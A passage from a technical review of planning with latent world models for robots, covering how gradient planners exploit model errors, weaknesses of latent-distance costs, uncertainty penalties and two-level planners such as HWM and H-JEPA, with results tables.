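In November 2026, Liu and colleagues measured optimism directly using a simulated four-legged robot in a maze with an overhead camera. The planner, H-JEPA, follows gradients at three levels, and the upper levels set subgoals for the lower ones. They saved the simulator's state at 720 moments when the robot had to replan and kept the subgoal fixed. They stopped the search after 0, 10, 30 or 90 gradient steps and executed each resulting plan from the same saved state.

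The true error, the squared latent distance between where the robot ended up and its subgoal, fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps. It was 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. Optimism rose from 8.6 to 16.7 over the whole search, so the predicted error fell by about 10 while the true error fell by only 1.9.

They also tested whether the same model still ranked good plans above bad ones. At 300 saved states, they executed eight plans from each of three sources: separate gradient searches, recordings that began in similar states, and a network trained to propose plans for a given goal. The table gives the correlation between the model's ranking of each set of eight plans and their true ranking.

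| Source of plans | Rank correlation | Model picks the best of eight (%) | True error of its pick | Average optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | −0.03 | 12.0 | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recorded actions | 0.41 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Learned proposals | 0.28 | 22.0 | 23.0 | 1.2 |

The model ranked heavily optimised plans no better than random guessing, which would pick the best plan 12.5% of the time. It ranked recorded actions most accurately, but those actions weren't chosen to reach the subgoal, and even the ones it picked ended far from the subgoal. The learned proposals had the lowest error because they were designed to reach the subgoal and the model could still compare them.

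A model can be accurate enough to rank plans but not to improve them by gradient descent. If it underestimates every plan's cost by 5, the ranking stays the same. But the error in the gradient depends on how quickly the cost error changes with the action, so even a tiny cost error can change the gradient's direction. For example, an error of $0.01\sin(1000a)$ never changes the cost by more than 0.01, but it can change the slope by as much as 10.

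### Using the model to choose plans

CriticJEPA therefore uses the world model mainly to choose between plans. At each level of the hierarchy, a proposal network turns random noise into candidate plans for the current state and goal. The network is trained without rewards, using each recorded stretch of actions as an example of how to get to the state it reached. CriticJEPA then simulates the candidates with the world model and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost.

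In a second version, the planner first improves every candidate with five gradient steps on

$$C_{\text{pred}}(a) + \frac{0.1}{d}\,\big\|a - a_{\text{prop}}\big\|^2,$$

where $a_{\text{prop}}$ is the original proposal and $d$ is the number of entries in the plan. The second term discourages the plan from moving far from the proposal. Liu and colleagues left the world models unchanged and averaged the results over three of them.

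| Planner | Success on standard tasks (%) | Success on new tasks (%) | Trillions of operations per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-JEPA gradient search | 67.6 | 74.7 | 131.0 |
| One proposal, no comparison | 44.7 | 45.3 | 0.25 |
| Best of many proposals | 78.7 | 87.3 | 1.62 |
| Five gradient steps, then the best | 89.1 | 92.0 | 5.11 |

The last planner gained 21.5 points on the standard tasks with about 1/26 of the computation. Adding more gradient steps didn't keep improving the results. On one model, success rose from 84.0% with no steps to 94.7% with two, then fell to 90.7% with twenty, much like the push whose result improves up to 1 and then gets worse.

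On some other tasks, less of the improvement came from the world model. In a cube-moving task, H-JEPA succeeded in about half of the trials, but a single proposal succeeded in all of them, so comparing proposals could not raise the success rate. On the hardest setting, Push-T with three levels, CriticJEPA raised success from 9.3% to only 22.7%.

### Telling exploitation from other failures

A plan can also fail without exploitation, when the planner never tried a good one. *Search or Scoring?* separates these cases by computing the predicted cost of a known solution. If that cost is lower than the predicted cost of every plan the planner tried, the search missed a solution it would have chosen. Otherwise, the model ranked at least one of the tried plans at least as high as the known solution.

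On Push-T, the search had missed the solution in 29 of DINO-WM's 34 failures, but it had done so in none of the 67 failures on the Metaworld arm tasks. On those arm tasks, the model predicted an average cost of 0.58 for the known solutions, whose true cost was zero, and only 0.32 for the plans CEM chose. The latent distance itself was sound. When the study computed it from the images the robot actually reached, a successful plan had a lower cost than a failed one 94% of the time. This fell to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the distance was computed from the latent states the model predicted.

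More search affects the two kinds of failure differently. With four times as many samples per round, DINO-WM's successes on Push-T rose from 62 to 70 of 96. On Metaworld, the larger search found plans with a lower predicted cost on 108 of 112 tasks, but successes fell from 45 to 43. A second model improved there from 27 to 34, although that difference could be due to chance.

Ignoring the model can even work better. The study retrieved 30 recorded action sequences that began and ended with the robot's hand in roughly the right places. Executing their average solved 127 of 168 new Metaworld tasks, while using the model to choose one of the 30 solved at most 87. Without information about where the hand should end up, averaging solved only 13.

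The study also made DINO-WM's predictor less precise by storing its numbers in 4 bits, while keeping the Push-T tasks and the planner the same. The share of failures that came from misranking rose from 22% to 91%, which is good evidence that prediction errors cause misranking.

A model may rank optimised plans poorly even if it guided the search well, because the plans left at the end of a good search are much alike. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, executed the last plans sampled by a CEM search in a simulated maze. After a full search of 9,000 plans, the plan the model ranked highest succeeded in 76% of episodes, and a random one of the last plans succeeded in 77%. The larger search was still worthwhile, since it raised the success of a single plan from 62%, with 320 samples, to 77%. Replanning raised it further to 91%. The stronger evidence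 of exploitation in the four-legged robot's maze is that optimism kept rising after the true error had stopped falling.

Zhang and Li also trained two replacement scoring functions. Both ranked a fixed set of plans better than latent distance did, but neither raised the planner's success rate.

Even an accurate model can seem inaccurate if the planner scores a moment that the agent never reaches, as with the toy cart that keeps planning to set off later. Judging the model by its success rate would then blame the model for a fault in the planner's scoring.

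In a workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Vesessook and Yang studied this problem in planners built on models like LeWorldModel. They tried scoring the last step the agent would execute. They also tried adding a cost at every step, which substantially improved results on a broader set of tasks. On a deceptive navigation task called Far Door, however, the best planner with a latent cost succeeded in only 26.5% of trials, while a version that set waypoints and reached them with a local controller succeeded in 78.8 to 92.7%. Changing which step is scored isn't enough, because a latent cost can favor a bad plan even when the model's predictions are right.

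### Penalising uncertainty

If the problem is optimism, the planner can add a penalty to offset it. *MOPO* (2020), a method for learning from recorded data, subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a).$$

Here $u$ estimates the model's uncertainty from an ensemble of networks, and $\lambda$ sets how cautious the agent is. PETS only averages over its ensemble, but MOPO penalizes uncertain actions even if their average predicted reward is high.

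In the push example, a penalty of $a^2/2$ would exactly cancel the model's underestimate of the cost, and the planner would choose the correct push of 1. With a penalty twice as large, it would choose 2/3, which is slightly too small, but the true cost of 1.11 would still be much lower than the unpenalised planner's cost of 2.

*MOReL* (2020) uses a hard cutoff instead. As *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes it, the method compares several networks' predictions of the next state. If any two differ by more than a threshold, the simulated agent enters a permanent halt state with a large negative reward. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar cutoff but ends the rollout without the added penalty.

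MOPO guarantees that its policy does about as well as any policy that stays where the uncertainty is small. This is useful only if the data cover a good way to do the task and $u$ reflects the model's real errors. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) remarks that, in practice, MOPO often fails to match expert performance even when the dataset contains it. The approach has still been useful outside simulation. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapted MOPO's penalty to train policies for real robots from recorded data.

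Pessimism based on ensemble disagreement can't help when the networks share the same mistake, as they can when trained on the same data. *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* examined an agent that had to keep to its lane and avoid obstacles. A probe could detect obstacles fairly well from the latent states of real images, scoring 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The score fell to 0.71 after 15 imagined steps, so the predictor was losing information about the obstacles. Disagreement within the ensemble scored only 0.52 as an obstacle detector and gave the planner no warning. The agent avoided none of the obstacles without direct access to their coordinates.

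### Checking the plan in a second way

*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026) adds a second test of whether the plan reaches its goal. In one Push-T search, CEM found a plan with a latent cost of 4.40, below the expert plan's 4.75. But its largest action was 2.32 times the expert's largest, so its movements were quite unlike the demonstration.

Pham and Bera's planner, LEAP, uses a small decoder to estimate physical quantities from the last two predicted latent states. It minimises the usual latent distance to the goal plus ten times the squared error in those quantities. To score well, a plan that exploits an error in the latent distance must now also have decoded quantities close to the goal's. Pham and Bera point out that neither term keeps the plan near the training data. However, the search starts near that data, from a plan proposed by a network that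 imitates expert actions, and LEAP clips the final actions to the allowed range.

Across four simulated tasks, LEAP succeeded in 94.8% of trials and took 1.28 seconds to plan, against 77.5% and 1.20 seconds for LeWorldModel with CEM. In a smaller comparison, CEM scored 77.0%, LEAP without the decoded term 91.0% and the full planner 96.5%, so most of the improvement came from the starting plan, the gradient optimiser and the clipping. LEAP also needs the goal's physical state in numbers, while CEM used only the goal image, so a robot with only a photograph of the goal can't use the second test.

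### Changing what the model learns

You and colleagues add a term to the training loss that makes the latent state easier to use for control. For a predicted latent state $\hat s_{t+1}$ and the measured physical state $y_{t+1}$, training also reduces

$$\big\| W \hat s_{t+1} - y_{t+1} \big\|^2,$$

where $W$ is a learned matrix. Their theory suggests that this linear link can slow the growth of errors along a rollout. Success rose by 7.8 percentage points on a cube task, 5.0 on two-room navigation, 2.8 on Push-T and 1.2 on a reaching task, with two to four training runs for each.

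Those gains are modest, and the new loss is still an average over recorded data, so by their own argument it can't remove holes. Training on longer rollouts has the same limit. It raised average Push-T success from 84.7% to 91.3%, but part of the difference came from one weak run with the single-step loss. You et al. conclude that removing holes requires either a penalty on unfamiliar states or data from where the model is wrong.

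Parthasarathy and colleagues collected such data in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*. They confirmed that DINO-WM predicted Push-T less accurately along its planner's trajectories than along expert ones. They then ran the planner's actions in the simulator, recorded the true outcomes and trained the model on them, repeating the process as the plans changed. This removed the accuracy gap. Without replanning, CEM's success rate rose from 78% to 90%, but the gradient planner Adam's went from 54% to 52%. The predictions were now good enough for CEM to compare plans, but apparently still not smooth enough for Adam to improve a plan by following gradients.

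Their other method, which nudges recorded actions and latent states towards larger prediction errors, also removed the accuracy gap and raised success to 94% with CEM and 82% with Adam. It needs no simulator because it keeps the recorded outcome as the target for the nudged action. This teaches the model to respond smoothly to small changes, but it can't show what a very different action would do. A robot without a simulator would have to carry out the doubtful plan to learn that from experience.

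## Does distance in latent space measure progress toward a goal?

Model exploitation comes from wrong predictions, but a planner can also fail when every prediction is right, if its cost is lower in states that are more steps from the goal. Joint-embedding planners run this risk because their cost is the latent distance to a goal image, and nothing in their standard training makes that distance correspond to the number of steps needed to reach the goal.

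### Stuck at the wall

Suppose a robot is at (−1, 0) and its goal is at (1, 0), with a wall along the line $x = 0$ whose only doorway is at (0, 4). The latent state is the robot's position, which is about as good an encoding as a designer could ask for, and the cost is the squared distance to the goal.

| Robot's position | Cost | Length of the route to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Start, (−1, 0) | 4 | 8.2 |
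| Against the wall, (0, 0) | 1 | 8.1 |
| In the doorway, (0, 4) | 17 | 4.1 |
| Goal, (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The cost falls as the robot drives up to the wall, but then has to rise to 17 before it can reach 0. From the wall, the robot must travel about 7.1 units, through the doorway and most of the way back down, before the cost drops below 1. If the robot moves half a unit per step, any planner with a horizon under 15 steps will leave it at the wall, even with a perfect model and an exhaustive search.

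Benjamin Bai found a similar problem in *LeMario* (2026), where he rebuilt LeWorldModel from scratch and trained it on 737,134 frames of Super Mario Bros. On held-out episodes, the model predicted five steps ahead better than strong baselines, and planning brought Mario within two and five pixels of nearby goals. But with a single goal image from further into the level, Mario couldn't reliably jump over the first major obstacle. The image was probably a poor guide because the camera follows Mario, so his position on the screen shows little about how far he has come, and because it includes a clock and enemies unrelated to progress. A distant goal also demands more of the predictor, so this example doesn't separate the effect of the distance measure from that of prediction errors.

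*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of the latent distance from prediction error by replacing LeWorldModel's predictor with the simulator. The simulator carried out every plan that CEM considered, and the encoder turned the resulting image into a latent state, so the predictions contained no error. On Two-Room, where a dot has to pass through a doorway, the planner reached goals 75 recorded steps away in 19 of 100 trials, compared with 24 with the learned predictor.

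They also mapped the cost by placing the dot at every point of a grid. For one goal, the cost ranked positions accurately when they were within 12 pixels of the goal along the route (rank correlation 0.91), but not over the whole map (−0.17). Some distant regions had a much lower cost than their surroundings, and the dot got stuck in them. On the Metaworld arm tasks, however, the problem was the predictions, not the distance.

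Even without a wall, latent distance flattens out far from the goal. Yu and Ye (2026), in *Time-to-Goal*, write the average squared distance between two states $k$ steps apart in a recording as

$$D(k) = B(k) - 2q(k),$$

where $B$ depends on the averages and spreads of the latent states, and $q$ on how closely the two states vary together. States far apart in time are almost unrelated, so $q$ barely changes with further steps. If SIGReg reached its target exactly, two unrelated states in LeWorldModel's 192 dimensions would have an average squared distance of 2 × 192 = 384, whether they were 100 steps apart or 1,000. In recorded trials in a four-room maze, Yu and Ye compared neighbouring moments at least 90 motor commands from a goal. The latent distance picked the nearer one 50.3% of the time, which is no better than tossing a coin.

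The latent states may still indicate progress if distance is measured along paths through recorded states. A method by You, Tao and colleagues links each latent state from the training recordings to its nearest neighbours and uses the length of the shortest path through this graph as the cost. On the 75-step Two-Room problems, this raised success from 27.3% to 94.6%. Straight-line distances between the same graph points gave only 41.3%, so most of the gain came from measuring distance along the path. Searching four times as many plans with the original cost added at most 3.2 percentage points on any task.

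This remedy needs no labels and no retraining, but it relies on neighbouring latent states being easy to move between. A gripper a few millimetres from a cube looks much like one holding it but cannot lift it. On Push-T with goals 100 steps away, the graph cost reached only 36% even with perfect predictions. All the goals came from episodes used to train the world model, so performance on unfamiliar goals is unknown.

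### What the latent state emphasises

A latent state can contain information that barely affects the distance to the goal. Suppose one coordinate holds the pusher's position with a spread of 1, and another holds the block's angle with a spread of 0.1. A probe can recover the angle exactly by multiplying by ten, but the squared distance uses the coordinates without rescaling. A plan that leaves the angle wrong by three spreads adds 0.09 to the squared distance, while one that leaves the pusher half a spread out of place adds 0.25, so the planner will choose the plan with the badly turned block.

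*Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Dubost and colleagues, 2026) defines a direction's *metric leverage* as its average contribution to the squared latent distance, and shows that this equals twice the variance along that direction. The paper also compares latent distances with distances between the true task states, such as block poses. For LeWorldModel, the rank correlation between the two was 0.13 on Push-T and 0.00 on a cube-moving task, although probes recovered most of the state accurately. For DINO-WM, the correlations were 0.70 and 0.46.

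Their method, SCALE, adds a loss to LeWorldModel's training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{corr}} = 1 - \mathrm{corr}\big(\|s_i - s_j\|^2,\; \|y_i - y_j\|^2\big),$$

computed over sampled pairs of images, where $s$ is the latent state and $y$ the true task state from the simulator. Average success rose on all five tasks with both CEM and iCEM, by between 0.3 and 11.7 percentage points. As a control, they used the same labels to train the encoder through a small network that had to output $y$. This made the state easy to decode but helped planning less than SCALE on every task except Push-T, which supports the idea that emphasis matters as well as presence.

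The correlation between latent distance and distance in the task state is a poor guide to success on its own. On Push-T, DINO-WM's distances matched the task state far better than LeWorldModel's, but DINO-WM succeeded in 51.7% of trials and LeWorldModel in 63.9%. SCALE matches latent distance to the straight-line distance between states, so its distances don't favor a path through a doorway over one that runs into a wall.

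An encoder may also omit information from the latent state. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* demonstrates this with a red ball that the agent moves and a white ball that bounces by itself. LeWorldModel's latent distances tracked the white ball (correlation 0.42) but not the red one (−0.01). Planning four steps ahead, the agent got the red ball to its target in 1.1% of trials.

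The remedy trains a small network $A$ to recover the objects' positions and sizes from the latent state, by reducing

$$\Big\| A(s_t) - \sum_i \big[\cos(W^\top b_i),\, \sin(W^\top b_i)\big] \Big\|^2 .$$

Here $b_i$ holds the centre, width and height of a box around object $i$, and $W$ is a set of frequencies. The sum doesn't depend on the order of the objects, so identical balls need no numbering. A plain sum of positions wouldn't either, but it would be the same for two balls at 1 and 3 as for two balls at 2. Success rose to 92.4% with one white ball, and from 1.9% to 67.2% with six. In the original failure, the position may have been encoded faintly rather than omitted, since SCALE's analysis predicts a near-zero distance correlation in that case too.

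Another weakness appears when different actions lead to almost the same latent state. In *Delta-JEPA*, Zhang and colleagues took 512 starting points in Two-Room and changed only the last action. LeWorldModel's average predictions for the different actions overlapped heavily. Their own model trains a decoder $D$ to recover the action from the change in the latent state, with the loss

$$\big\| D(s_{t+1} - s_t) - a_t \big\|^2 .$$

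The decoder recovers five actions from the change in latent state over five steps. If the encoder collapsed, every change would be zero and the decoder could not recover the actions, so Delta-JEPA does not need SIGReg. Giving the decoder both latent states instead of their difference cut Push-T success from 89.1% to 76.5%, but barely changed success on the cube task.

The table compares the success rates (%) of LeWorldModel and each modification. The figures for SCALE are averages over five search budgets with iCEM, and those for the graph cost are from tests with goals 25 steps away.

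| Modification | Extra information for training | Two-Room | Push-T | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCALE | True task state | 82.5 → 92.7 | 63.9 → 68.3 | 64.3 → 70.8 |
| Spectral targets | Boxes around objects | 84.0 → 86.0 | 91.2 → 95.2 | 66.4 → 70.0 |
| Delta-JEPA | None | 74.9 → 100 | 84.5 → 89.1 | 64.1 → 79.3 |
| Graph cost | None | 91.4 → 99.8 | 90.6 → 91.2 | 47.6 → 57.9 |

LeWorldModel's score on Two-Room ranges from 75% to 91%, so only comparisons within a row are reliable. Still, the two methods that don't use labels improved on their baselines about as much as the two that do, and sometimes far more.

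The need for labels such as block angles matters for LeCun's hope of learning mostly by watching, because internet videos don't include them. Hu, Dubost and colleagues also had to choose the labelled variables separately for each task, and they left out velocities. An object detector could supply the boxes for the spectral targets, but the experiments took them from the simulator. Delta-JEPA needs only the recorded actions that the predictor already requires.

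Readings from a robot's own joints are a cheaper label, because the robot measures them as it moves. Fu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Parsimonious Latents*, use them to distil DINOv2's features, which include textures and lighting that don't matter for control. A linear map compresses the features $x_t$ into a small latent state $s_t$, and training reduces

$$\|\hat s_{t+1} - s_{t+1}\|^2 + \|\hat p_{t+1} - p_{t+1}\|^2 + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + \lambda_2 \|\hat x_t - x_t\|^2 ,$$

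where $p_t$ is the joint reading and hats mark the model's estimates. The alignment loss pulls part of the latent state towards the joint reading from the same moment and away from other readings. The last term keeps enough of the visual features to prevent collapse.

This *task-centric* model beat DINO-WM on three simulated manipulation tasks, but only matched the strongest baseline on easier tasks such as the maze. For manipulation, a trained network rather than CEM generated the latent trajectories, so those results are better evidence for the compact latent state than for distance as a cost function. In addition, joint readings describe the arm but not the object it has to move.

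### Learning how many steps remain

Recordings already contain some information about progress, because they show which states came first. Yu and Ye leave LeWorldModel unchanged and train a small network $f$ on top of it, with the distance $d(s, s') = \alpha \|f(s) - f(s')\|$. From each recording they draw a state $s_t$, a later state $s_{t+k}$ and a still later one $s_{t+k+\Delta}$, and reduce

$$\max\big(0,\; m + d(s_t, s_{t+k}) - d(s_t, s_{t+k+\Delta})\big).$$

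The loss is zero once the later state is further away by at least the margin $m$. With this distance as the planning cost, average success on four long tasks rose from 32.7% to 63.0%. The biggest gain was for a four-legged robot in a maze, from 18.0% to 58.7%. Success on the cube task rose from 32.0% to 63.3%, but Yu and Ye also halved the planning horizon for that task, so the new cost may not account for the whole gain. Averaging the cost over the whole rollout on the cube task, instead of using only the final state, cut success to 4.0%. Yu and Ye suggest that averaging penalised the time the gripper needs to get into position.

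*Progress-JEPA* (2026), first published as *Temporal-Distance JEPA*, trains its planning cost on the number of steps between states. The cost is directed, so it can be higher from A to B than from B to A. This raised Two-Room success from 97.4% to 100%. On the cube task, the model with this extra training scored 14.2 points higher than LeWorldModel even when it planned with the ordinary latent distance instead of the new cost.

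Time order is an unreliable measure of progress when a recorded trajectory wanders. If a robot circles a room for a minute before leaving, its starting point will seem a minute further from the door than it is. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, reduce this problem by collecting their own trajectories and cutting out loops. Their planner first plans from states close to each goal, where the raw latent distance usually works. A small adapter learns to give later states on successful routes a lower cost, and the planner then uses this learned cost to plan from further away.

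In a two-room task where the wall blocked the straight line to the goal, adapting the distance cost raised success from 4 to 22 of 23 trials without changing the encoder or world model. When the wall and door moved, the adapted cost correctly ranked 77.1% of pairs of positions across the wall, compared with 48.5% for the raw distance. But the adapter needed 6,121 practice runs and a signal indicating when the goal had been reached. A robot with more than two coordinates would need many more runs to cover the possible starting points.

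A goal-conditioned value function can instead combine the best parts of different recordings. Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models*, a paper that LeCun co-wrote, charge the agent 1 for every step it spends away from the goal $g$. They train the encoder so that the value of a state is minus its latent distance to the goal:

$$V(s, g) = -\|\mathrm{Enc}(s) - \mathrm{Enc}(g)\|.$$

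For each recorded step from $s$ to $s'$, they compute the error

$$\delta = -1 + \gamma \overline{V}(s', g) - V(s, g)$$

and reduce $|\tau - \mathbf{1}_{\delta<0}|\,\delta^2$, with $\tau$ close to 1. The bar means that training treats that value as fixed. This is temporal difference learning, as in TD-MPC, but the step count takes the place of a reward from the environment.

The lopsided weighting favours the better continuation. Suppose one recording passes from $s$ to a state 4 steps from the goal, and another passes from $s$ to a state 9 steps away. Ignoring the discount, they give distances of 5 and 10 from $s$. Ordinary squared error would produce an estimate of 7.5, while the weighted error with $\tau = 0.9$ produces 5.5. The value can therefore approach the length of a good route even if no single recording followed the whole of it. When outcomes are random, the same weighting favours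 lucky outcomes as if they came from better actions, a bias that Destrade and colleagues acknowledge.

They trained on random movements and planned with MPPI. The last row uses a *quasi-distance*, which can differ between going from A to B and going from B to A. Figures are success rates in percent.

| Training of the encoder | Wall, small moves | Wall, larger moves | New mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
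| Prediction, with a penalty against collapse | 55 | 89 | 54 |
| Value, with ordinary distance | 63 | 94 | 49 |
| Value, with quasi-distance | 71 | 96 | 63 |

The maze results come from 80 problems, so the quasi-distance's advantage there is about seven problems. Training the encoder on prediction and value together worked worse than training it on value alone and fitting the predictor afterwards. It may therefore be harder to learn a latent space that both measures steps well and makes prediction easy.

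The learned value is also less reliable far from the goal. With discounting, a state $d$ steps away has an ideal cost of $(1-\gamma^d)/(1-\gamma)$, so one more step adds $\gamma^d$. For $\gamma = 0.98$, the second step adds 0.98 but the 101st adds only 0.13, which small errors in the network can easily hide. Random recordings also contain few examples of distant states and goals. Destrade and colleagues suggest using several latent spaces, with the higher ones covering longer stretches of time.

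## How can the agent plan over long horizons?

LeCun proposes handling long tasks with a planner that has several levels. Each level works in its own latent space, covers a longer stretch of time than the level below, and sets subgoals for the level below. He sketched a two-level version in 2022, and two research teams that included him built working versions in 2026.

### Why one level isn't enough

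Suppose a robot arm takes a minute to clear a plate from a table and receives 10 actions a second. A one-level plan has 600 actions, and with seven numbers per action, the planner must choose 4,200 numbers. CEM with 300 samples and 30 rounds would make 5.4 million predictor calls, 120 times as many as for a five-step plan. The 300 samples would also cover the 4,200-dimensional space very thinly.

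Prediction errors also have longer to grow. If each step adds an error of 0.01 and the dynamics amplify existing errors by 1% a step, the worst-case error is 0.64 after 50 steps and 391 after 600.

The third difficulty is the cost function. Far from the goal, latent distance barely changes as the agent makes progress, and many tasks require the agent to move away from the goal first. A learned value function can estimate costs beyond the planning horizon, but it is also least reliable far from the goal.

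Subgoals can ease all three problems. If an upper level divides the minute into 12 five-second stretches and describes each with four numbers, it searches over 48 numbers, using rollouts of 12 steps. The lower level searches over the 350 numbers for the current stretch, using rollouts of 50 steps. With the same CEM settings, the two levels together need 558,000 model calls, about a tenth as many as planning without subgoals.

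Subgoals also change the shape of the cost. The robot at (−1, 0) got stuck at a wall on the way to its goal at (1, 0). With the doorway at (0, 4) as a subgoal, the squared distance to the current target falls steadily from 17 to 0 on the way to the doorway, and again from 17 to 0 on the way to the goal. Even a planner that looks one step ahead can follow this decrease. An upper level could find the doorway by planning two long steps, because only a route through it ends at the goal.

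### LeCun's two-level planner

In the 2022 design, a second encoder turns the ordinary latent state $s_0$ into a coarser one, $S_0 = \mathrm{Enc}_2(s_0)$. A second predictor works on the coarse states and takes longer steps. In LeCun's diagram, one upper step covers two lower steps. The upper level solves

$$\min_{c_1, c_2} C(S_2), \qquad S_1 = \mathrm{Pred}_2(S_0, c_1), \quad S_2 = \mathrm{Pred}_2(S_1, c_2),$$

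and the lower level then solves

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_3} C(s_2, c_1) + C(s_4, c_2), \qquad s_{t+1} = \mathrm{Pred}_1(s_t, a_t).$$

The upper level's "actions" $c_1$ and $c_2$ are conditions, rather than movements, that the lower-level states must meet for the upper level's predictions to come true. $C(s_2, c_1)$ measures how far the state $s_2$ is from meeting the first condition. LeCun points out that control engineers have long treated commands this way. For example, a simple servo receives a target position and moves in proportion to its distance from that position.

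The coarse states are supposed to make long predictions possible by leaving out detail. For example, a driver can predict roughly when the car will arrive, but not every turn of the wheel over the next half hour, because that depends on traffic lights and other cars.

This procedure runs from the top down, so it sets the upper level's conditions before testing whether the lower level can meet them. LeCun thinks it would be better to optimise both levels together. He also gives each level its own latent variable for what the agent can't know in advance.

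### From New York to Paris

The 2022 paper illustrates the idea with a commute to work. LeCun's favourite example in talks is a trip from his office at New York University to Paris, which he breaks into steps in a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

| Goal | Subgoals |
|---|---|
| Be in Paris | Go to the airport, catch a plane |
| Be at the airport | Go down to the street, hail a taxi |
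| Be on the street | Go to the lift, ride down, walk out |
| Be at the lift | Stand up from the chair, open the office door, walk over |
| Be standing | Move the muscles, millisecond by millisecond |

Only the first subgoal in each row needs a detailed plan at the start. LeCun says that planning every muscle movement for the whole trip would take too much computation and would also be impossible, since nobody knows beforehand how long the taxi will take. His 2026 lecture slides place such unknowns at different levels, with the choice of airline at the upper level and traffic and obstacles at the lower.

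The slides use distance to Paris as the top-level cost and list Newark among the possible airports. Newark lies west of Manhattan, so a taxi there takes the traveller further from Paris. A one-level planner that minimized geographic distance to Paris over the next few minutes would never choose that taxi ride.

In 2022 LeCun called hierarchical planning a largely unsolved problem and left open how the configurator could learn to break up a task. In the 2024 interview he said that nobody knew how to train a system to learn the right levels of the hierarchy. He conceded that a language model could write the upper levels of a plan if its training included similar trips, and that people also mostly learn such plans from others. But he argued that words can't describe how to stand up from a chair in enough detail to do it.

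### Learned policies at two levels

Several earlier systems had hierarchies, but most used policies where LeCun wanted search. His paper cites Director, which *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) introduced the same month. Director has a learned world model and two policies. The upper policy picks a latent state as a goal and is rewarded for progress on the task and for exploring. The lower policy learns to reach whatever goal it receives. With Director, a simulated four-legged robot learned to cross a 3D maze using its own camera and joint readings, without a map or overhead view.

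Director had to practise each task and collect rewards for it. Control engineers had built hierarchical MPC that needed no rewards, but mostly for systems with few state variables or known dynamics.

### HWM: two time scales in one latent space

Wancong Zhang, Basile Terver and colleagues, LeCun among them, built a hierarchy that searches at both levels in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026). To their knowledge, it is the first world-model planner to solve real-robot tasks in which the arm must first move away from the goal, given a single goal image and no training on the task. Their method, HWM, adds an upper predictor to an existing world model. The difficulty is that recordings contain motor commands but no upper-level actions. HWM therefore trains a network $A$ to compress each stretch of commands into a short vector, a *macro-action*, and trains it together with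 the upper predictor to reduce

$$\big\| \mathrm{Pred}_2\big(s_t,\, A(a_t, \dots, a_{t+k-1})\big) - s_{t+k} \big\|_1 .$$

The macro-action keeps the information that helps predict where the commands lead. For the robot arm, it consists of four numbers. When the planner used concatenated raw commands instead of macro-actions, success on the longest maze tasks fell from 83% to 37%.

Both levels use the same latent space. The upper planner searches for macro-actions that lead to the goal image, and the first state it predicts becomes the lower planner's target. The agent executes part of the lower plan, then both levels plan again. Here the upper action summarises movements, and the predicted state is the condition the lower level must meet. In LeCun's sketch, the upper action is itself that condition.

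HWM extended three world models. Success rates are in percent.

| Task | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Real arm, pick up and place a cup | 0 | 70 |
| Real arm, pick up and place a box | 0 | 60 |
| Real arm, open or close a drawer | 30 | 70 |
| Push-T, goal 25 steps away | 84 | 89 |
| Push-T, 50 steps | 55 | 78 |
| Push-T, 75 steps | 17 | 61 |
| New mazes, 5–8 cells | 100 | 100 |
| New mazes, 9–12 cells | 84 | 95 |
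| New mazes, 13–16 cells | 44 | 83 |

The arm results come from V-JEPA 2-AC, given a single goal image and none of the subgoal images that a person had supplied in its original tests. When the team gave the one-level planner one handmade image of the grasp, it succeeded in 80% of trials with both objects. Its world model could therefore handle the task, but the planner had lacked a subgoal. HWM found usable subgoals most of the time.

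A larger one-level model didn't produce the same gain. On the longest Push-T tasks, it succeeded in 15% of trials with 98 million parameters, while the two-level system succeeded in 61% with 94 million. The gap in the maze is less certain, because a separate comparison in the same paper reports 63% success for the one-level planner on the longest routes instead of 44%.

One long step helps only if its prediction error is smaller than the error that short steps would accumulate over the same time. On robot recordings, the lower model was more accurate up to one second ahead, and the upper model's single step was more accurate beyond a second and a half.

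### H-JEPA: a latent space for each level

When the levels share a latent space, the upper level's subgoal can include details such as the exact pose of a robot's legs. The lower level then has to match the pose as well as the position, although only the position matters for getting through a maze. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, October 2026) gives each level its own encoder, which turns the latent states of the level below into more abstract ones. Each level also has its own action encoder and predictor. All levels train together, each with LeWorldModel's loss in its own latent space.

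The lowest level is LeWorldModel, whose predictor covers five motor commands at a time. Each higher level covers twice as many commands per prediction as the level below, and a small transformer combines each pair of lower-level actions into a macro-action of four numbers.

To check a plan against a subgoal, the lower planner passes its own predicted state through the upper encoder and measures the distance there:

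$$\min_{a_0, a_1} \big\| \mathrm{Enc}_2(\hat s_2) - \hat S_1 \big\|^2 .$$

The lower level handles anything the upper encoder ignores. This is closer to LeCun's idea of a condition, since "at the airport" doesn't specify which foot is forward.

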